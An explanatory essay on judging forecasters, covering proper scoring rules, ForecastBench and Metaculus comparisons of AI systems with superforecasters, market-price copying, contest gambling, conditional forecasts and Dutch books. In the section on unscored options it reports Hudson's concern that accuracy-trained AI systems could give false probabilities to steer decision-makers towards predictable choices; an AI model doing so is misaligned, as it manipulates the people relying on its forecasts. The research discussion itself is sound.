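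Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is zero only if the forecaster states their true belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some rules that look reasonable lack it, including the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The table shows the score that someone who believes 70% should expect under each rule, where lower is better.

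| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain-distance rule, the forecaster does best by pretending to be certain.

The other term, p(1 − p), depends on the event. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability should expect a score of 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore requires adjusting for difficulty.

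For the same reason, the score gives little credit for skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A second forecaster, who has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. A health ministry worried about pandemics might still prefer the first forecaster, who is better at predicting rare events.

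Researchers often report calibration as well. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated and provides no useful information.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes its two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from templates and public statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, where people have already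 put a probability on the event.

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how the scoring operates from the benchmark's public code and data. Each round has 250 questions of each kind. For each market question, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due. The overall score weights the two kinds equally.

People and AI systems have mostly answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error on the due date from the forecaster's:

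adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)².

If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, the market price implies 30% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from how well forecasters in general did on them.

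Since March 2026, the institute has converted the result into a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. If A is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error over all the market questions, then the index for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(A + C)).

In August 2026 the superforecasters had A = −0.0173, and C was 0.0769. The formula gives 75.6, which matches the published figure.

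Because C changes as new questions come in, the index can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. Comparisons based on the index also shift. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the market-question scores of the superforecasters and the best AI system into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's value of C, the same adjusted scores would give 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error about a third larger.

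### The state of the contest

Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models in 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested. The superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence from Metaculus. Extending the trend in a straight line gave November 2026 as the likely date for models to match superforecasters, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

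In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

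Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. In a preliminary table covering only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute warned that the results might shift and were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes a more direct test, in which Metaculus has its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined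 each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

Metaculus scores the bot team against the professionals with a logarithm, which also makes a proper rule. If the bots gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave h, the bots score

100 × ln(b/h).

A negative score means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
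|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a p-value of 0.935, and the interval in the table follows from that p-value. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is tiny. They would lead by that much if they gave a probability of 60.2% to everything that happened and the bots gave 60.0%.

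The professionals did better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot, down from nine in spring. The choice of bots for the AI team also made a large difference, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The summer result therefore supports a claim about a group of the best bots but provides little evidence about the average bot.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, point the same way but are weaker evidence. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. (De Neufville works with Preseen.)

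Rankings in an open tournament also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. A Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "equal"

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that the test had too few questions to tell them apart. With only five questions, a superforecaster and a person picking numbers at random might well show no significant difference.

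The interval around the summer tournament result runs from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6, so the data do not rule out a six-point gap in either direction. A gap of that size is the difference between assigning a probability of 60% to the outcome that occurred and assigning it 56.5%, which could matter to someone who uses many forecasts.

To show that two forecasters are about equal, researchers should decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit were five points, the spring result would just pass, because its interval ends at −4.87. The summer result would fail, so it is weaker evidence of equality even though its measured gap was smaller.

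The bots' improvement since 2025 is much clearer than the exact ranking. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 lies entirely below the intervals for both 2026 seasons, so the bots have closed most or all of a large gap in about a year.

ForecastBench needs new human forecasts before it can show much more. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, still citing the July announcement as evidence.

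### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, replied to the July announcement within days. It stands to lose business if clients believe that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters do. But its objections concern published details of the test, which others can check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, but defends it by adjusting for difficulty, which means comparing each side with the market on the questions that side answered. This adjustment works only if the market is equally hard to beat in both periods. An AI system that beats market prices today by the superforecasters' old margin is a better forecaster than they were if prices have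 become more accurate since 2024, and a worse one if prices have become less accurate.

Dominus also tested whether an easier or harder mix of questions had skewed the people's results. Reweighting for the mix moved the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change. But this does not show whether superforecasters would do better today. They might, since they can now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A new round in which superforecasters consult current models would give more current results, but it would compare AI with people who use AI.

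The superforecasters also have few market questions with known answers. They answered 90 in 2024, and only 57 had resolved two years later, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076. Those 57 questions determine half of the superforecasters' overall score because together they count as much as the 521 dataset results. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the standard that AI systems are supposed to have reached is uncertain. The superforecasters may have been lucky or unlucky in 2024, so this uncertainty could favour either side.

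Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Each question averaged about eight forecasters, while even a basic job for a Good Judgment client has at least 16. Those forecasters update as news arrives and have critics to challenge them. The company cites earlier experiments in which teams of forecasters beat individuals.

This objection has some merit, but the test favored people in another way by using the median of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained in 2025 that comparing this median with a single model was unfair to the model. That complaint is weaker now that systems like Cassi's combine several models. Metaculus also let its professionals see and discuss one another's forecasts,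 and they still finished only 0.26 points ahead.

Tests of this kind also leave out most delayed and ambiguous outcomes, because they need answers that arrive soon and that nobody disputes. Good Judgment points out that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new situations with little data. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while Metaculus's tournaments include numerical and multiple-choice ones. But Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months, and it had to throw out 30 of its original 327.

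Good Judgment's evidence that humans still lead is weaker than its criticism of the test. The company reports that AI has not matched superforecasters in its client work, but calls that a small sample. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight of them a year, so neither record is long. The company also pointed to the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

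### Copying the market price

An AI system can get a respectable score on market questions without forecasting anything if its prompt contains the market price, because it can repeat that price. Good Judgment quotes findings by the ForecastBench team that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Paleka and colleagues explain that comparing a model's accuracy with that of human traders is circular if the model copies the market price, because the test then compares the traders' forecasts with themselves. People can see the price too, but they enter prediction markets to beat it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every forecaster the price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

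Dominus did this with 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench. An entrant who repeated the price in the prompt every time would have a Brier Index of about 70.9. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying the price would score. These baseline models cannot look up news, but the best competition entries can, so the experiment doesn't show that the leading systems depend on the price to the same degree.

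Forecasts close to the market price do not prove that the forecaster copied it. One anonymous entry near the top of the table had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price. But about half of all market questions had a price below 5% or above 95%, and on those any competent forecaster will give a probability close to the price.

Dominus's main finding is that, of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some entries will beat the market by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 could plausibly be no better or worse than the market. If each of those had a 2.5% chance of appearing better by luck, about two would. Before the correction, two entries did appear better, Cassi's system and the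 superforecasters' median.

The arithmetic is correct wherever it can be checked against the published figures. For instance, the index formula reproduces the leaderboard scores in both April and August. The counts of 442 and zero depend on Dominus's own code, which is public. But the claim that nobody beat the price they were shown needs some qualification.

The test used the adjusted score, which compares each forecast with the market price on the due date, ten days after the price shown in the prompt. The later price was a harder target because it was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. If forecasters were compared with the price they saw, they would gain about 0.0076 on average, about a third of Cassi's measured lead of 0.0220, and some entries might then pass the corrected test. The institute uses the later price because it is still a reasonable target for systems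 that can look up current prices.

The finding that no entry beat the market also depends on correcting the wins separately from the losses. If Dominus had used one two-sided correction for all the results, the hundreds of clear losses would have made the threshold much easier to pass, and both Cassi's system and the superforecasters would probably have counted as beating the market. The separate correction is the better choice here, because the poor performance of weak entries shouldn't make it easier to declare that a strong one had skill.

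Without any correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these figures are fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The superforecasters were indeed the human benchmark from the start, but the argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard, largely on the same results.

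Cassi led the market by an average of 0.0220, and the superforecasters led it by 0.0173. The difference is about 0.005, but the two intervals together imply a margin of error of about ±0.024, which is larger than either lead. The data on market questions are therefore compatible with a substantial advantage for either Cassi or the superforecasters, or with no advantage for either.

Copying matters to the ministry because a question about its own pharmacy programme will have no market price, and a system that does well by staying close to the market price may do much worse without one. Metaculus's tournaments are more informative about how a system would do without a price because the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, though a bot could still look up a market on a similar question.

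### Betting everything on one event

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but this may not give them the best chance of winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can top a leaderboard by betting on one event that affects many questions, such as an election.

Suppose a contest has 100 questions, each about whether a different event will happen, and all of them resolve after an election that the left and the right are equally likely to win. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if the left wins and a 20% chance if the right wins. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question, while a gambler assumes that the left will win and answers 80%.

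| | Left wins | Right wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The gambler's expected Brier score is much worse, but they have an even chance of beating every honest forecaster. If a second gambler bets on the right to win, one of the two can expect to beat the honest forecasters whatever the result. Asking more questions about the same election would not help, because the answers are strongly correlated.

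People do play contests this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said they chose answers to maximize their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It is unclear whether AI systems do the same, because their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. Even if they don't, when hundreds of systems enter, some will be overconfident in a direction that happens to be right, and those will rise to the top. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did, as Good Judgment notes.

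The same problem affects evidence in favour of people. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races. These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, but the superforecasters would also have led if the Republican had won. Three races, in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, account for about three-quarters of that lead. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A national swing tends to move many states together, so these may be closer to one good forecast than to three independent ones.

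Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates, so that no single election or war can decide the result. Metaculus chooses its bot team on a separate set of questions, but this gives only partial protection because those questions come from the same months and may depend on the same events. Its repeated tournaments help more. The bots came close to the professionals in both spring and summer 2026, on different questions each time, so a single lucky bet is unlikely to explain their progress.

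## From accurate forecasts to good decisions

An AI system that forecasts as well as the best people may not choose as well as they do. The best evidence that it would comes from a tournament whose questions closely resembled investment decisions.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had people and AI models predict which of 30 new American technology products would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 campaigns launched after the models' training cutoffs, and nearly all were still running when the researchers collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, so the models could not have memorized the results.

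Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Nineteen models each compared every project with every other in both orders, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the projects by the number of comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers made three comparisons each, together covering the same 870. Three investors, who were students or recent graduates of a leading business school with experience in fields such as venture capital, ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

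The researchers then measured how well each ranking matched the ranking by money raised. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and guessing gives 0 on average. The last column of the table shows how much the five projects a forecaster ranked highest raised in total, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
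|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically clear (p = 0.001), while its lead over the best investor is borderline (p = 0.063). Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67, and combining all the models or all the people also gave worse results than Gemini alone. The only pairing that did better was Gemini with another model, which raised the correlation to 0.77, but that gain could easily be chance. The researchers only averaged finished rankings, so people and models might do better if they worked together on a forecast.

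These results come from a Meehl-style comparison with a real criterion, whereas the ratings of business plans mostly showed whether AI agreed with investors. But 0.74 is probably too high an estimate of what Gemini would do again, because it was the best of 19 models and the top score in a large field is usually partly luck. In a second sample of 26 projects, with no human forecasters, its correlation was 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 reached 0.69. All 19 models averaged 0.51 in the first sample, which is still above the best investor, so the case for AI doesn't depend on one lucky model. Someone who had to pick a model in advance could still have picked badly, since two of Anthropic's leading models at the time ranked near the bottom.

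The human data were limited. Three investors are too few to represent their profession, and each manager saw only six of the 30 projects, so the managers' combined ranking is assembled from separate opinions about parts of the list.

The column on money depends almost entirely on two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. Together they raised $910,610, or 78% of the top-five total. Any forecaster with both in their top five scored at least 78%, and any forecaster who missed one scored at most 67%. The managers must have had both, and the best investor must have missed at least one. That is why the managers, as a group, scored far higher on money with a correlation of 0.19 than the investor did with 0.45.

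The criterion is also narrow. The last campaign closed four weeks after the forecasts, and the money raised shows what the public would pay for after reading a web page, not whether the company delivered the product or survived its first year. Csaszar and colleagues call the money raised an incomplete proxy for a venture's performance. They add that the result of a decision such as an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer carries it out, whereas the Kickstarter forecasters had no influence on the result.

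### Four steps to a choice

The tournament gave its forecasters only one job. The researchers had already chosen the question and supplied the 30 options, and the amount raised settled which was best. The health ministry would have to do all of this itself:

1. Choose the question. The ministry could ask how to prevent heart attacks, how to narrow the gap between rich and poor districts, or whether prevention is the best use of the money at all.
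2. Generate options. Somebody has to think of the pharmacy programme and the clinics, and of anything that might be better than both.
3. Forecast the result of each option.
4. Weigh the results, including their costs, their risks and who benefits.

Forecasting contests measure part of the third step. They mostly test predictions of what will happen, while the ministry needs to know what would happen under each option. Excellent forecasts also cannot make up for a failure at an earlier step. Suppose the pharmacies would add 9,000 years of healthy life, the clinics 6,000, and a tobacco tax that nobody proposed 20,000. A forecaster with perfect foresight would recommend the pharmacies, and the country would gain 11,000 fewer years than it would have from the tax.

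### When the better forecaster gives the worse advice

More accurate forecasts can lead to worse decisions, even when the options are fixed and the forecasts are about ordinary events. Suppose a hospital can pay 10 to prevent a possible loss of 100, and it faces this choice in 100 cases. The true risk of the loss is 50% in half of the cases and 20% in the other half. Adviser A puts these risks at 50% and 5%, and adviser B puts them at 80% and 20%.

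A is exactly right about the first group and B about the second. Their expected Brier scores are

A: [0.25 + (0.05 − 0.2)² + 0.16] / 2 ≈ 0.216

B: [(0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.25 + 0.16] / 2 = 0.25,

so A is the better forecaster. But the hospital should pay whenever the risk is above 10%, because the expected loss is then more than 10. On B's advice it pays in all 100 cases, at a cost of 1,000. On A's advice it pays in the first 50 cases, which costs 500, and leaves the other 50 unprotected. Those have a 20% chance of losing 100 each, so they cost another 1,000 on average, for a total of 1,500.

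B's error was twice as large as A's, but it did no harm because 50% and 80% both call for protection. A's smaller error crossed the 10% line. At a different price, the advisers change places:

| Price of protection | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Anything from 0 to 100, equally likely | about 2,830 | 3,000 |

The last row shows when the Brier score is a good guide. If the price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, the expected cost per case is

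50 × (Brier score + average risk),

so the forecaster with the better score always saves money. An organization whose decisions vary this widely can reasonably choose advisers by Brier score. A ministry that mostly buys cheap protection against large losses cares much more about errors near the bottom of the scale. Near-equal scores for AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench don't show that they would be equally useful to it. If researchers know the costs, they can correct for this by scoring each forecaster on the decisions that their forecasts would have led to.

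This remedy works because both possible costs are known and the hospital's payment doesn't change the underlying risk, whereas the ministry's programmes do affect what happens.

### Forecasts about the option not taken

To choose between programmes *a* and *b*, the ministry needs a conditional forecast of the result of adopting each one. Once it has adopted *a*, nobody can score the forecast for *b*.

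Forecasters also have a reason to mislead when forecasts about rejected options go unscored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example from a decision market, where experts bet on the result of each option before someone chooses one. A manager must hire one of two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the first. But if the expert bets honestly, the manager will hire the second developer and cancel all bets on the first, so the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by using misleading bets to push the second developer's estimate below 70%. The manager then hires the worse developer, and the expert profits from having corrected that developer's estimate.

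An adviser with no money at stake can face a similar temptation. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from earlier work that also holds for the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose programme *a* has a 50% chance of meeting its target and *b* has a 25% chance. An adviser who knows this expects a score of 0.25 if the ministry picks *a* and 0.1875 if it picks *b*, because *b*'s outcome is easier to predict. By claiming that *a* has only a 20% chance, the adviser gets the ministry to pick *b* and can expect a better score. Hudson worries that AI systems trained for accuracy could learn to steer people towards predictable choices in this way.

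Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest forecasting the single best policy for every expert only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts forecast. If an option has no chance, an expert's pay cannot depend on what would have happened had it been chosen. Two experts who disagreed only about that option would therefore expect the same pay from any given forecast, so no payment rule could make honesty the single best policy for both.

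When every option does have a chance, the payment rule is simple. If the ministry takes an option with probability *d*, it divides the usual score for that option by *d*. The expected score is then

*d* × (score / *d*) = score,

so an expert has nothing to gain from influencing the choice. It is the same correction as importance weighting.

Random choice sometimes selects the worse option. If the ministry believes *a* is better but picks *b* 5% of the time, and *a* really is better by 3,000 years of healthy life, it gives up 150 years on average. It can reduce the chance of picking *b* to 1%, but must then multiply scores for *b* by 100, so one unlucky forecast could ruin an expert or bankrupt the scheme. Hudson also doubts that people can commit themselves to choosing at random when one of the options is bad enough. A minister who let a lottery decide a national programme would probably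 lose office if it picked the worse option. The method is more realistic for small decisions that recur.

Two papers propose ways to avoid the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more forecasters compete, and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering the ministry towards the more predictable programme then does not improve a forecaster's score, because everyone's accuracy rises together. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a simple artificial environment. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on something observable that stands in for each option's result. The ministry could use a small pilot of each programme. If the pilots were a valid proxy, it could then always pick the programme it preferred. Neither method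 can show whether the officials or the AI made the better forecast for the rejected programme.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when everyone is honest, because a forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy includes whatever the adoption would imply about the state of the world. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous writer Dynomight, compares these forecasts to statistics on vitamin D. People with high levels of it die less often, but mainly because they are richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Similarly, an AI system asked for the smoking rate "if the ministry opens clinics" might correctly give a high figure, because the ministry is more likely to open clinics when smoking is rising. A minister who read this figure as the effect of the clinics would reject them for no good reason.

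Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Overcoming Bias) that forecasts conditional on a random decision avoid the problem, because a coin toss carries no information about smoking. Astral Codex Ten suggests telling an AI forecaster to estimate the effect of the choice, and the company FutureSearch added this as a feature after seeing a draft of the article. An AI system isn't betting, so it may well try to answer the question as meant, but its answer still can't be graded without random choices or something equivalent.

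### Whether short-range accuracy lasts

The ministry also needs forecasts for ten years ahead, whereas most scored forecasts cover a few months. Old long-range forecasts are little help because many were too vague to judge or, as the funder Open Philanthropy notes, relied on figures that nobody reliably measures any more.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has some of the few usable data. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters for the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last answers came in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report these average Brier scores over all three periods:

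| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other forecasters and a formula that always predicted the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. On borders, their expertise gave them no advantage. Forecasts further into the future were less accurate on both subjects, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

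So some long-range skill exists, and it lasted longer on the subject where specialists knew something useful. This gives only limited support for extrapolating from short-range results, because it compares just two subjects. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them specialists, and the only new nuclear powers in the data were India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm.

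Their data on nuclear war show how forecasters who consider a disaster less likely can score better than others until it happens, and then fall behind. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Had one happened in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

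The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the link between short- and long-range forecasts more directly. In 2022, specialists and superforecasters, 169 in all, answered questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others in 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic and that four months of argument hardly moved either side. A natural way to decide whom to believe would be to compare the two groups' accuracy on the early questions.

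The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates.

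This result shows only that the more accurate forecasters did not share a distinct view of the long run that others could adopt. Their short-range skill may still carry over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The lack of a distinct shared view may also partly be noise, because 38 questions are too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

Accuracy also varied widely between topics, which the averages did not show. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups were badly wrong, but someone planning around AI would have done better with the specialists. A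 good general record is therefore not enough to choose an adviser on a particular topic.

AI forecasters are too new to have a long-range record, and a 25-year backtest would leak information about the outcomes into their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the AI systems are competent by current human standards, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

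### Cheap forecasts and the choice of question

One of those forecasts took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. De Neufville thinks this difference in speed and cost may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A single probability is hard to use, because people making a decision need to know why something is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to answer all these questions. At $8 each, forecasts for 100 versions of its programme would cost the ministry $800, and it could then ask what would make the best versions fail.

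This would help with the second and third steps, but searching through many versions tends to select one whose forecast is too high. Suppose all 100 versions are equally good, and the forecasts are unbiased with independent errors whose standard deviation is 500 years of healthy life. On average, the version with the highest forecast will look about 1,250 years better than it is, compared with about 280 years if there were only two versions. The ministry should therefore discount the highest forecast more heavily the more versions it has compared, or get a new forecast for that version from a system whose errors are different.

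Making forecasts easy to produce also does not settle who decides what to ask. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the benchmark leaves out formulating the right questions. Csaszar and colleagues likewise suggest that in settings like theirs, people may contribute most by framing questions beforehand and acting on the forecasts afterwards. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence that people are better than AI at choosing questions. The contests gave both sides the questions, so they did not test this skill.

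At least one study has tried to measure how informative forecasting questions are. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then said how likely each event was and how far it would shift their own estimate. Questions scored higher the more their answers were expected to shift the estimate, so an event that would shift it a lot but was nearly impossible scored low. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025).

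The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the people who wrote the popular questions were not trying to inform views about extinction. The scores also depend on how eight people expected the answers to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. But the method could be used to compare people with AI. Officials and an AI system could each write 20 questions about the ministry's programmes, and forecasters who did not know the source could score them.

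The ministry would need to change the scoring to account for whether an answer could change its decision, since an answer can shift a belief a long way without doing so. Suppose it expects 9,000 years of healthy life from the pharmacies and 6,000 from the clinics. If a question might raise the pharmacy estimate to 12,000, the answer would be informative, but the ministry would choose the pharmacies anyway. A question that might lower the estimate to 5,000 is worth paying for, because the ministry could then switch to the clinics.

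## Judging decisions by consistency, agreement and reasoning

The ministry can never check a forecast about the programme it rejects against an outcome, and it cannot check a forecast about 2036 in time. Researchers can still assess whether an adviser's judgments contradict one another, whether independent advisers reach the same answer, and whether the reasoning behind a recommendation is sound. The ministry could do all of this soon after receiving the two recommendations.

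### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose the AI system gives a 60% chance that the country's smoking rate will fall below 10% by 2036 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who bet according to both forecasts would pay up to $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the rate falls below 10%, and up to $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets at those prices would cost $1.10, and exactly one would pay $1, so the buyer would lose $0.10 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The ministry therefore knows before 2036 that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though it can't tell which.

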